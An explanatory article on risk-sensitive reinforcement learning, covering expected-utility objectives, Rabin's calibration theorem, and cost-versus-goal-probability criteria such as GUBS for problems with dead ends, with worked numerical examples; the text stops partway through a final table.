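# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning: maximising expected utility when some actions are unsafe

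## What does a reinforcement learning agent maximise, and what makes an action unsafe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from rewards, which are numbers that score the result of each action. The agent usually aims for the highest average total reward. Such an agent will accept a small chance of disaster whenever doing so slightly raises the average. In risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, the aim also depends on the spread of possible totals. One way to do this, taken from decision theory, is to assign each possible total a utility, a number for how much it is worth to the decision-maker, and look for the behaviour with the highest expected utility. The choice of aim matters most in fields such as robotics, finance and healthcare, where one rare bad outcome can outweigh many good ones.

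### States, rewards and value

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that the next state is s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. It is stationary if it does not change over time.

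*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two states. In the ordinary state, the agent can choose "safe", which gives a reward of 0 and keeps it there, or "risk", which gives a reward of 1. After "risk", the agent stays in the ordinary state with probability 0.99. With probability 0.01, it moves to a bad state that it can never leave, where it receives a reward of −10 at every step.

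The return is the total reward of one run, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the sum finite when a run has no end. Thoppe and colleagues set it to 0.9. An agent that lands in the bad state receives −10 at every step forever, for a discounted total of −10 / (1 − 0.9) = −100.

The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. Values obey the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it. For a policy that takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), it reads:

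V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

For the policy that always chooses "risk", the value of the ordinary state satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.99V − 0.01 × 100), which gives V ≈ 0.917. Always choosing "safe" gives 0. The equation for the best policy replaces the average over actions with a maximum. Thoppe and colleagues solve this equation and get about 0.917 for "risk" and 0.826 for "safe". The second figure is the value of choosing "safe" once and "risk" from then on.

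So the policy with the highest average return takes the 1% chance at every step. Over an endless run, it is certain to reach the bad state, after 100 steps on average. Discounting makes this look acceptable because a distant loss of 100 counts for little today.

### Two ways to learn values

An agent that knows all the probabilities and rewards can solve the Bellman equation by dynamic programming. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes reinforcement learning as working on the same equation using only sampled transitions, each a record of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. In the simplest setting, the agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state and action, and corrects an entry a little each time it gets new evidence.

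A Monte Carlo estimator waits for the run to finish and moves the entry towards the return that actually followed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ G − Q(s, a) ]

The step size α sets how far the entry moves. If α is 1/n at the nth visit, the entry is the average of all the returns so far. The textbook chapter *Monte Carlo Methods* confines the method to tasks in which every run ends whatever the agent does, because an unfinished run has no return to average. This rules out the two-state example, where an agent that always plays safe never finishes a run.

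A bootstrapping estimator does not wait. It takes the next reward and fills in the rest of the return with the table's current estimate for the next state. The method SARSA gets its name from the sequence it uses (state, action, reward, state, action):

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action the agent really takes next. Q-learning uses the action that currently looks best in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it:

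Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The two rules differ because learning agents do not always take the action that looks best. In ε-greedy exploration, a common scheme, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε so that it keeps trying every action.

A short run shows that the estimators respond to a disaster at different speeds. In this run, an equivalent final reward of −100 replaces the endless bad state and ends the run. Suppose the table holds 2 for "risk" and 0 for "safe", with α = 0.1. The agent takes "risk" and survives, then explores and takes "safe", then takes "risk" again and falls. After the first step, SARSA's target is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, which lowers the entry for "risk" to 1.9. Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which raises it to 2.08. The Monte Carlo estimator updates only at the end, when the return from the first step is 1 +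 0.81 − 72.9 = −71.09, which lowers the entry to about −5.3. One run proves little, and whether these estimates converge to the right values is a separate question.

Rawat defines a method as on-policy if it evaluates and improves the policy the agent follows while collecting experience. An off-policy method uses that experience to evaluate a different policy. SARSA is on-policy, so its value estimates include the losses from the agent's own exploratory mistakes. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the return of the best policy, even while the agent explores. Plain Monte Carlo averaging is also on-policy, but an off-policy version reweights each return by how likely the other policy was to produce it.

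### What the average leaves out

Two policies with the same expected return can carry very different risks. If "risk" paid 0.9 instead of 1 in the two-state example, always choosing "safe" and always choosing "risk" would both have an expected return of exactly 0, but the distributions of their returns would be very different.

| | Always "safe" | Always "risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 0 | 0 |
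| Share of runs with a return above 8 | none | 64% |
| Share of runs with a return below 0 | none | 21% |
| Share of runs with a return below −50 | none | 5% |
| Worst possible return | 0 | −89.1 |

An agent that compares means has no reason to prefer either policy. Someone who watched a few runs might well prefer "risk", since most of its runs end close to 9.

A utility function u measures how much each return G is worth to the decision-maker. The expected-utility objective is to choose the policy with the highest average u(G) rather than the highest average G. The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in the eighteenth century that a gambler should care about the logarithm of his gains.

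The curvature of u determines a decision-maker's attitude to risk. Suppose a coin toss pays 100 or nothing, with a mean of 50. If u is the square root, the expected utility is half of 10, or 5, which is also the utility of a sure payment of 25. That sure payment is the gamble's certainty equivalent. It is below the mean because u flattens as returns grow (it is concave), so the second 50 adds less utility than the first. A decision-maker with a concave u is risk-averse. If u is a straight line, the certainty equivalent is 50 and the decision-maker is risk-neutral, like the ordinary reinforcement learning agent. If u(x) = x², which steepens as returns grow (it is convex), the certainty equivalent is about 71. This decision-maker is risk-seeking and would turn down a sure 60 to keep the gamble.

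Multiplying u by a positive constant or adding a constant to it changes no choices, so a measure of how strongly u bends should not change either. The usual measure is −u″(x) / u′(x), which is positive for risk aversion and can vary with x. For the square root, it shrinks as the return grows. Any strictly concave utility function ranks "safe" above "risk" in the table, because the two policies have equal means and only "risk" has any spread. When the means differ, the ranking depends on how strongly u bends.

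### When an action counts as unsafe

An action is unsafe if it can lead to a state that the designer wants the agent to enter rarely or never. *SafeAdapt* (2026) gives a strict formal definition, which divides states into safe and unsafe ones and counts an action as unsafe if there is any chance that the next state is unsafe. A state is safety-critical if at least one of its actions is unsafe, and a safe policy takes a safe action in every safety-critical state. If the bad state in the example counts as unsafe, then "risk" is an unsafe action because it has a 1% chance of leading there, and it would be equally unsafe if the chance were one in a billion.

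This label covers only the next step, but failure often becomes unavoidable before the agent reaches an unsafe state. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has stumbled beyond recovery but has not yet hit the ground. If the unsafe states are those in which the robot lies on the ground, the stumbling robot is still in a safe state. It is more useful to distinguish viable states, from which some policy can keep the robot out of the unsafe states indefinitely, from unviable states, which are either unsafe already or bound to lead to failure. Failure is usually easy to define, but working out which states are unviable is hard. Some authors use "safe" to mean "viable".

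"Unsafe" also covers outcomes that differ greatly in severity, and an agent can recover from some of them. A robot that collects empty cans may let its battery run flat, lose reward worth three cans, get a lift back to its charger and carry on. That loss counts towards the return like any other negative reward, and the agent can make the mistake a few times and learn from it.

A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal, so entering one permanently loses everything the agent could still have earned. Someone can restart a run in a simulator, but a machine in the real world may not get another. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) deals with such settings, including surgical assistance and autonomous driving, where a single bad action can do irreparable damage. In its model, the agent can either abstain for a sure reward of 0 or commit to an action whose reward is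 at most 1 but has no lower limit.

There are also outcomes that the designer would not accept in exchange for any reward. They can't be identified from the transition probabilities, because they depend on which trade-offs the designer considers acceptable. The bad state in the two-state example is a dead end, but it is not unacceptable in this sense, because its reward is −100 and an agent that maximises the average will still risk entering it. With a larger finite penalty, the agent would still take the risk if the probability of the bad state were small enough. A designer who wants to rule out an outcome entirely probably has to express that as something other than a number in the reward.

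### Chance and ignorance

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the odds. In practice it often doesn't, which is a different source of risk. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2022 and found no general definition of risk. It separates domain risk from exploration risk. Domain risk comes from chance (aleatoric uncertainty), since the same action in the same state can turn out well or badly. Exploration risk comes from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), when the agent may run into something bad because it has not yet tried enough to know how to avoid it. *R2L* (2025) makes the same division.

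An agent can remove exploration risk by learning about its environment. As Villalobos-Arias and colleagues point out, an agent in a world without chance can walk around a hole once it knows where the hole is. But experience cannot remove the 1% chance attached to the "risk" action. The agent can only learn what that chance is and decide whether to keep choosing the action.

Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, represent uncertainty about the transition probabilities by treating them as random. For each possible set of probabilities, they average over chance outcomes to get an expected value. They then apply a risk measure, which turns the spread of these values into one number.

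In the original two-state example, suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that "risk" never leads to the bad state and that it does so 2% of the time. The chance of reaching the bad state at the first step is still 1%, but always choosing "risk" is now worth 10 in the harmless world and about −6.8 in the dangerous one. An agent that maximises the average over the two worlds would choose "risk", which averages 1.6, while one that maximises the worst-case value would choose "safe" to avoid the possible −6.8. Benyamine and colleagues also distinguish probabilities that stay fixed for the whole run from those that vary at random from step to step. If the two worlds alternated at random, "risk" would carry an ordinary 1% chance of reaching the bad state at every step, and its average value would return to 0.917.

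If the world is fixed, the agent can learn which world it is in. After 50 "risk" actions without a fall, its belief in the dangerous world should drop from 50% to about 27%. But it can gather this evidence only by taking the risk, and it can be certain that the world is dangerous only after a fall.

An agent with too little experience can also misjudge the probabilities of outcomes. Some methods learn the whole distribution of returns instead of just the mean, which should reveal rare disasters. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) treats these methods as addressing randomness in returns, and aims its own method, ReMax, at the uncertainty that comes from too little exploration. But a learned distribution can miss a disaster that never occurred in the runs it was learned from. If each "risk" action has a 1% chance of a fall, 50 in a row will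 pass without one about 60% of the time, and an agent with only that record has no evidence that the bad state exists.

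## What changes when the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility?

Even an agent that knows all the odds needs a rule for weighing a large, uncertain reward against a smaller, sure one. Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. The safe route returns 6 for sure. The risky route returns 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is p·u(10) + (1 − p)·u(0). With u(0) = 0, the risky route is better exactly when

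p > u(6) / u(10)

The ratio on the right is the break-even probability. Four utility functions give very different values for it, although all four rank a return of 10 above 6 and 6 above 0.

| Utility function | Break-even probability | Certainty equivalent of the risky route at p = 0.7 | Better route at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (linear) | 0.60 | 7.0 | risky |
| √x | 0.775 | 4.9 | safe |
| 1 − exp(−0.3x) | 0.878 | 3.6 | safe |
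| x² | 0.36 | 8.4 | risky |

With a square-root utility function, for instance, the risky route at p = 0.7 has an expected utility of 0.7 × √10 ≈ 2.21. A sure return of 4.9 has the same utility, and the safe route has a higher return than that.

An agent that maximises the average return also trades reward against probability, but at a fixed rate, accepting half the probability for twice the reward. A utility function changes that rate. Under the square root, the reward has to quadruple to make up for half the probability, while under x² it only has to grow by 41%. Under 1 − exp(−0.3x), the rate gets worse as the reward grows, because the function never reaches 1. The robot therefore needs a chance of success above u(6), or 83.5%, before it will give up a sure 6, however large the reward on the risky route.

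The linear row of the table is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (Nauman and Cygan, 2023) describes it as a special case of a more general objective. The paper applies this idea to errors in an agent's value estimates rather than to chance in its returns, but the two objectives are related in the same way.

### When only a target matters

A threshold utility is 1 if the return reaches a target and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability of reaching the target, so an agent that maximises expected utility chooses the policy most likely to reach it.

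Changing the target can change whether the robot avoids or takes risks, even if the routes and their odds stay the same. With a target of 5, the safe route always succeeds and the risky route succeeds with probability p, so the robot takes the safe route unless the risky route is also certain to succeed. If the designer raises the target to 8, the safe route always fails, so the robot takes the risky route even if p is only 1%.

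Corlay and Sibel (2023), in *Minimizing the Outage Probability in a Markov Decision Process*, found the same reversal in a problem with many steps. In their version of the can-collecting robot, searching earns 0.9 per step, but with a low battery it carries a 20% chance of a breakdown, which brings a penalty of 1. Waiting earns a safe 0.4 per step. With a discount factor of 0.8, a robot that starts with a low battery and waits forever gets exactly 2, while one that always searches gets 3.18 on average. They computed the policy most likely to beat a given target. When the battery is low, the robot should wait if the target is 1.8 and search if it is 2.2.

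This objective suits tasks in which every shortfall is equally bad. *R2L* uses it for route planning, where the aim is to arrive within a time budget rather than to keep the average journey short. A similar objective maximises the probability of reaching a goal state and does not count penalties incurred on the way. However, a threshold utility does not distinguish small failures from large ones. If the target is 5, a return of 4.9 is as bad as a return of −1,000, and an agent that can no longer reach its target has no reason to avoid further damage.

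When the target is uncertain, utility rises more gradually with the return instead of jumping at a single value. If the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, the safe route reaches it 60% of the time and the risky route reaches it with probability p. The break-even probability is then 0.60, the same as for an agent that maximises the average return. If low targets are more likely than high ones, the agent becomes more cautious. The function 1 − exp(−0.3x) is the probability that a return of x meets a target drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of about 3.3.

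### The argument from axioms

Expected utility is only one possible way to combine rewards and probabilities. The main argument for it comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 derived it from conditions on preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, so every policy amounts to a lottery over returns.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the rivals to expected utility, sets out four axioms. Completeness means that the decision-maker either prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that a preference between A and B stays the same when both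 are mixed in the same proportion with the same third lottery.

The two-route example shows how these conditions lead to expected utility. By continuity, there is some p at which the risky route is as good as a sure 6. Suppose the designer puts this break-even probability at 0.775 for a sure 6 and 0.447 for a sure 2. Consider a policy that returns 6 or 2 with equal probability. By independence, the designer can replace each return with its equivalent gamble between 10 and 0. The policy is therefore as good as a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.5 × 0.775 + 0.5 × 0.447 = 0.611, and 0 otherwise. Every policy with returns between 0 and 10 reduces to a gamble of this kind, and the best policy is the one whose gamble has the highest chance of paying 10. If the utility of each return is its break-even probability, that chance is the policy's expected utility.

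Some plausible-looking alternatives to expected utility can make an agent choose an option that is never better and sometimes worse. *R2L* lists one such criterion, the mean return minus λ times the variance. Suppose λ = 0.3 and a fair coin toss pays 10 or nothing. The mean is 5 and the variance is 25, so the toss scores 5 − 7.5 = −2.5. An agent using this criterion would choose a sure 0 over the toss, although the toss never pays less than 0 and might pay 10. An agent that maximises the expected value of an increasing utility function never makes this mistake.

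Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. Maurice Allais devised two choices that test it. The first is between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million. The second is between a sure $1 million and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people choose the chance of $5 million in the first and the sure $1 million in the second. With u(0) = 0, the first preference requires 0.10·u(5m) > 0.11·u(1m), and the second requires the reverse inequality, so no utility function fits both.

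Some defenders of expected utility reply that winning nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than just winning nothing, because it comes with regret. This removes the contradiction, but if outcomes can always be redescribed like this, the axioms hardly rule anything out. Others accept the Allais preferences as rational and change the theory. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a function r(p) replaces p, the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. With linear utility and r(p) = p², the break-even probability in the two-route example is √0.6, or 0.775, the same as for an expected-utility maximiser with a square-root utility. We therefore can't tell from that choice alone whether the designer values each extra unit of reward less or gives more weight to bad outcomes.

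The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the most widely discussed worry about theories that give up independence is that their followers will be inconsistent over time, for example by making a plan and later wanting to abandon it. This matters more for an agent that takes thousands of steps than for someone choosing a lottery ticket, and it is a good reason to start from expected utility. However, expected utility also assumes continuity, which a designer violates by ruling out an outcome entirely, for instance with a constraint.

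### Whose utility, and over how many runs?

The axioms do not determine u. Two designers can both satisfy them even if one would send the robot down the risky route only if p were above 0.95 and the other would do so at 0.4. The choice of u has to come from someone's preferences, which depend on circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* recounts an example from Daniel Bernoulli, in which a lottery ticket gives a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and otherwise nothing. Bernoulli thought a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it but a pauper could not.

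The designer of an artificial agent writes down its utility function, so it matters little here that philosophers disagree about whether a person's utility function describes something real or merely summarises their preferences. Deciding whose preferences the agent's function should reflect is harder. If the delivery company gains from the faster route while pedestrians bear part of the risk, one utility function has to cover both groups. Utilities based on individual preferences have no common unit, so the designer must also judge how much weight to give each group, which the axioms do not determine.

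The designer also has to decide whether u applies to one run or to many runs together. The traditional argument for maximising an expected value is that it gives the best results in the long run. By the law of large numbers, the average utility over many independent runs is very likely to be close to the expected utility. But some decisions come up only once, and repeated ones may not be independent. The argument also assumes that the utility of many runs together is the sum of the utilities of each run, which is often false.

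Suppose the robot makes 100 trips, with p = 0.7 and independent outcomes. The safe route returns 600 in total. The risky route returns 700 on average and falls short of 600 only about 1% of the time. If the designer defines utility as the square root of each trip's return, the safe route is better on every trip, because a risky trip has a certainty equivalent of 4.9 and a safe trip returns 6. Taking the square root of the total return instead favours the risky route, because 100 risky trips together have a certainty equivalent of about 699.

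Both designers maximise expected utility with the same function. The first approach makes sense if a good trip can't make up for a bad one, perhaps because each trip serves a different customer. The second suits a company that cares only about its total takings. If a failure destroys the robot, however, the risky route earns only about 23 on average before that happens, compared with 600 for the safe route, so even an agent that maximises the average total should take the safe route. The designer then needs to model the lost trips correctly, but doesn't need a more cautious utility function.

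### Rabin's calibration theorem

The economist Matthew Rabin raised a different objection in 2000. He proved that if a concave utility function produces even mild caution about small gambles over a wide range of wealth, it must produce absurd caution about large ones. For example, someone who maximises expected utility and would turn down a coin toss to lose $100 or win $110 at any level of wealth must also turn down a coin toss to lose $1,000 or win any amount at all. Even if they refuse the small bet only while their wealth is at most $300,000, with $290,000 they would still refuse an equal chance of losing $20,000 or winning $160 billion.

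Wakker (2005), in *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem*, gives a short derivation for a coin toss to lose 10 or win 11. Refusing it at wealth x means that

u(x + 11) − u(x) < u(x) − u(x − 10)

If a person with wealth x refuses a bet with equal chances of winning 11 units and losing 10, the 11 units above x add less utility than the 10 units below it. Because the utility function u is concave, its slope at x + 11 can be at most 10/11 of its slope at x − 10. If the person refuses the bet at every level of wealth, the slope falls to at most 10/11 of its previous value with every 21 units of added wealth. After 2,100 units, it is at most (10/11)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.007%, of what it was.

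The same shrinkage limits the value of any prize. If utility is scaled so that a small gain at current wealth adds one unit of utility per unit of money, an unlimited gain adds at most 21 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 231. The slope grows by at least a tenth for every 21 units of money lost, so losing 200 lowers utility by more than 300. No prize can therefore make up for an equal chance of losing 200. A tighter calculation shows that the same is true of losing 100.

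Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, reply that the theorem affects only the version of expected utility in which u applies to a person's final wealth. If u applies instead to income, the gain or loss from the choice at hand, every choice starts from zero. Refusing a small bet then reveals only the shape of u near zero, not its slope thousands of dollars away. For example, someone whose utility is linear except that losses count double would refuse an even chance of losing 10 or winning 11, but would accept an even chance of losing 100 or winning 201. Cox and Sadiraj admit that the income version also has an implausible consequence, because it implies that the amount people put into risky investments does not depend on their wealth. They propose a utility function that takes wealth and income as separate inputs.

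Wakker objects that this gives up the classical theory. If the same final wealth can have different utilities depending on where the person started, the theory has become reference-dependent, which few people consider rational. The dispute is partly about what "expected utility" covers and partly about the factual question of why people refuse small bets.

Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017), in *Resolving Rabin's Paradox*, tested this with 77 students in Rotterdam. When offered a coin toss to lose €10 or win €11, 88% refused. Some theories attribute such refusals to people distorting probabilities, so the researchers measured each student's distortion and adjusted the odds to cancel it. Even then, 87% refused. The researchers also described one choice in two ways. In both versions, students could take €11 for certain or a gamble that would leave them with either €22 or €1. When the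 bad result was described as a loss of €10, 78% refused the gamble, but only 62% did when every result was described as a gain. A theory based on final wealth predicts no difference. The gap is modest and the sample is small, but the students' utility for such amounts was close to linear and they weighted losses about twice as much as gains, which also fits the explanation that they judged results as gains and losses rather than as final wealth.

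Replacing expected utility with another theory may not avoid the problem. Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to general theories that do not use expected utility.

A reinforcement learning agent's return usually starts from zero in each run, as income does, but if u applies to the return of the whole run, the reward collected so far acts as wealth. Rabin's argument therefore applies to an agent that, at every level of accrued reward, refuses a bet with equal chances of losing 10 and gaining 11. Resetting the zero point at every step would avoid this, but the agent could then value the same final return differently depending on how the reward was accumulated.

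The practical danger is fitting u to small stakes and then relying on it for large ones. The function 1 − exp(−0.3x) produces caution that looks reasonable for returns between 0 and 10. But if a failure on the risky route returned −100 instead of 0, the robot would refuse that route unless the chance of failure were below about one in 90 trillion. An agent with linear utility would accept a chance of up to 3.6%. If a designer would accept at most one in a thousand, and u(0) = 0, u(6) = 0.878 and u(10) = 1, then u(−100) should be about −121. The exponential function, on the same scale, gives about −11 trillion.

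## How should an agent weigh cost against the probability of reaching its goal?

Many tasks have a goal that the agent either reaches or misses, and every step towards it has a cost. A delivery robot uses time and battery charge on the way to a customer's door, and if it falls down a flight of stairs, it will never get there. Its designer has to decide how much extra cost to accept for a better chance of arriving.

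Planning researchers usually model such tasks as stochastic shortest path problems, which are MDPs where every action has a positive cost until the agent reaches the goal. The best policy has the lowest expected total cost. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, point out that the usual model assumes the agent can reach the goal from every state, which excludes catastrophes such as an aeroplane crashing in a storm. An agent in a dead end keeps accumulating cost forever, so any policy that might enter one has an infinite expected cost. If every policy carries this risk, the agent can't use expected cost to choose between them.

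In *GUBS*, Freire and Delgado (2017) illustrate the choice with a person who wants to cross a river. A bridge 10,000 metres upstream is perfectly safe. The person can also walk part of the way and swim, but the current may carry them down to a waterfall. This risk is smaller the further upstream they start swimming.

### Four older criteria

The simplest criterion is to choose the policy most likely to reach the goal, regardless of cost. This still works when every policy may fail, and Kolobov and colleagues also use it to identify dead ends. But it gives an agent no reason to prefer a route costing 10 to an equally reliable one costing 10,000.

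The dual criterion breaks such ties by choosing the lowest-cost policy among those with the highest probability of success. One version counts only the cost of successful runs. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) also counts the cost of a failed run before it enters a dead end. In both versions, even a tiny gain in probability justifies any cost. The person at the river has to walk all the way to the bridge, because even a swimmer who starts 9,000 metres above the waterfall has a very small chance of not getting across. *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta e algoritmo de busca*, a master's thesis by Crispino (2023), gives the example of a traveller who leaves for the airport days early to maximise the chance of catching a flight.

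The dual criterion violates the continuity axiom from the previous section. A certain but costly success ranks between a zero-cost success and a failure, yet no gamble between the zero-cost success and the failure is exactly as good as the costly success.

A designer can instead make expected costs finite again by letting the agent give up at any time for a penalty D. Suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.90 and its successful runs cost 1,000 on average, while another succeeds with probability 0.89 and its successful runs cost 1. If a failed run costs only the penalty, their expected costs are 900 + 0.10D and 0.89 + 0.11D, so the more reliable policy is better only if D is above about 89,900. If its successful runs cost 10,000 on average, D has to be above about 900,000. Freire and Delgado prove that in any given problem a large enough D makes the agent choose the more reliable of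 two policies, but that no single D does so in every problem.

An agent with a finite penalty D also gives up whenever success would cost more than D. This is a fault if reaching the goal must take priority over cost, but sensible if failure really has a finite cost. A courier company that can refund a lost parcel for €500 shouldn't spend €5,000 to deliver it.

If D, the penalty for failure, is too low, the agent may even prefer to fail. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) gives an example with two routes. The safe route always succeeds, at a cost of 20. The risky route succeeds 40% of the time at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails after a cost of 5. With D = 10, the risky route has an expected cost of 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19, so the agent takes it, although it fails more often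 and costs more when it succeeds. In this example, the agent takes the safe route once D is above about 11.7.

Discounting also makes the cost of an endless failure finite, so the discount factor sets a penalty for failure, even if the designer chose it for another reason. With a cost of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100. In an example from Crispino, the agent can either incur an immediate cost of 1,000 for a good chance of reaching the goal or enter a dead end where each step costs 1. For any γ below 0.999, it chooses the dead end. A higher γ would fix this example, but no γ below 1 works in every problem.

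Researchers still build on the older criteria. *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Pereira and de Barros, 2026) introduced two learning algorithms, Finite-Penalty Q-learning and Dual Dyna-Q. Both did much better than standard and discounted methods on grid navigation and planning tasks with dead ends.

### Adding a utility for success

Freire and Delgado's own model is called GUBS, short for Goals with Utility-Based Semantics. It gives a run with total cost C the utility

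U = u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it does not.

Here u is a utility function over cost and K is a constant bonus for success. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected U, so GUBS is an expected-utility objective in the sense of the previous section.

Freire and Delgado want any run that reaches the goal to be better than any run that doesn't, whatever the two runs cost. Among successful runs, the cheaper one should be better. They prove that three conditions are enough to guarantee this:

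- u stays between a lowest value Umin and a highest value Umax;
- u falls strictly as cost rises;
- K is greater than the range R = Umax − Umin.

Any successful run is worth more than any failed run, because a successful run is worth at least Umin + K, which is more than Umin + R = Umax, and a failed run is worth at most Umax. Under the second condition, a successful run is worth more when its cost is lower.

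This priority applies to finished runs, not to policies. A GUBS agent can still accept a lower probability of success in exchange for a lower cost, but there is a limit to how much probability it will give up. Suppose policy A reaches the goal with probability P and policy B with a smaller probability P′. At worst, A's costs are so high that u(C) is always Umin, so its expected utility is at least

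Umin + K·P

At best, B's successes are free. Its failures go on costing forever, so they are worth Umin. B's expected utility is therefore at most

P′·Umax + (1 − P′)·Umin + K·P′ = Umin + P′·(R + K)

The agent can prefer B only if the second figure is greater than the first, which means that

P′ / P > K / (R + K)

In the example with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89, P′/P is about 0.989. If R = 1, K/(1 + K) reaches this value at K = 89. For any K above 89, the agent chooses the more reliable policy, even if its cost is a million and the other policy's cost is zero. Under the finite penalty, by contrast, the D needed for this choice grew with the more reliable policy's cost.

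When K is below 89, the choice depends on the costs. Suppose u(C) = exp(−0.1C), which falls from 1 at no cost towards 0, and every success costs exactly 1,000 under A and 1 under B. A is then worth about 0.90K and B about 0.89 × (K + 0.905), so the agent switches to A when K reaches about 80.5. With K = 1, it would prefer B even if B's probability of success were only 0.48.

The bound also suggests how to choose K. With R = 1, certain success at unlimited cost is worth K relative to endless failure, and certain success at zero cost is worth K + 1. K/(K + 1) is therefore a break-even probability like those in the previous section. A designer who would give up certain success at any cost for a zero-cost attempt only if the attempt had at least a 90% chance of success should set K to 9.

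If u fell more and more steeply as cost rose, it would eventually drop below any limit. A bounded u must therefore flatten out somewhere, and where it does, the agent is risk-seeking about cost. With exp(−0.1C), for example, a sure cost of 10 has a utility of 0.37, while an even chance of a cost of 0 or 20 has an expected utility of 0.57. The agent would take the gamble, although both options have the same average cost.

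### The river experiment

Freire and Delgado tested GUBS on a smaller version of the river, a grid 5 squares wide and 100 long. The agent starts on one bank, one square upstream of the waterfall, and has to reach the opposite bank level with the waterfall. Every move costs 1. Moves on the banks and the bridge always work, but in the river the current carries the agent one square downstream with probability 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the version. The bridge is at the far end of the grid, so the safe route takes 201 moves: 98 up the bank, 4 across and 99 back down. An agent that puts the probability of success first always takes this route, however weak the current is.

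The researchers compared GUBS with a finite penalty and with discounting. They ran GUBS with exp(−0.1C) and 83 values of K from 0 to 30. They also tried 72 penalties from 1 to 10,000 and 16 discount factors from 0.75 to just below 1.

With K = 1, the GUBS agent reached the goal with a probability above 0.96 in all three versions. Since the bridge offers certain success, the bound guarantees only a probability of at least 0.5, so it is a weak guide to what the agent will do in a particular problem. The safe route was the best policy only in the version with the strongest current.

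When the current was 0.4 or 0.6, all three methods offered similar combinations of cost and probability. When it was 0.8, GUBS had a lower probability of success than the other two for the same average cost. Freire and Delgado attribute this to the shape of u, and the gap narrowed when they replaced the 0.1 in the exponent with smaller values, down to 0.01. They describe the function as risk-averse, but the gamble between costs of 0 and 20 shows that it is risk-seeking, and their 2019 paper classifies it that way. A risk-seeking agent may accept a higher average cost for a chance of a very low cost, which puts it at a disadvantage when methods are compared by average cost. With a smaller exponent, u is closer to a straight line over the costs in this problem, so the agent's choices depend more on the average.

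The exponent also affects how much risk the agent will take to avoid the bridge. Suppose K = 1 and a successful swim always costs 30. With 0.1 in the exponent, the agent swims only if its chance of success is above 95%, because costs of 30 and 201 are both so high that the difference between them hardly matters. With 0.01, a chance of about 65% is enough. A designer who sets K without considering the scale of u may therefore get an agent that is much more or less cautious than intended.

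The experiment shows that GUBS can produce sensible compromises, but it doesn't show that they are better than those from a well-chosen penalty. GUBS has the advantage that its limit on the lost probability of reaching the goal holds in every problem without retuning K.

### Why the cost already paid matters

In an ordinary MDP, the best action depends only on the current state. Under GUBS it can also depend on the cost accumulated so far, because u flattens as costs build up, so each further unit of cost matters less while the bonus K stays the same.

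In Crispino's example, the agent has two useful actions. One costs 20 and succeeds with probability 0.8, and the other costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.7. Failure is permanent either way. With u(C) = exp(−0.1C) and K = 1, the expected utilities are as follows.

| Cost already paid | Expensive action (80% success) | Cheap action (70% success) | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.33 | cheap |
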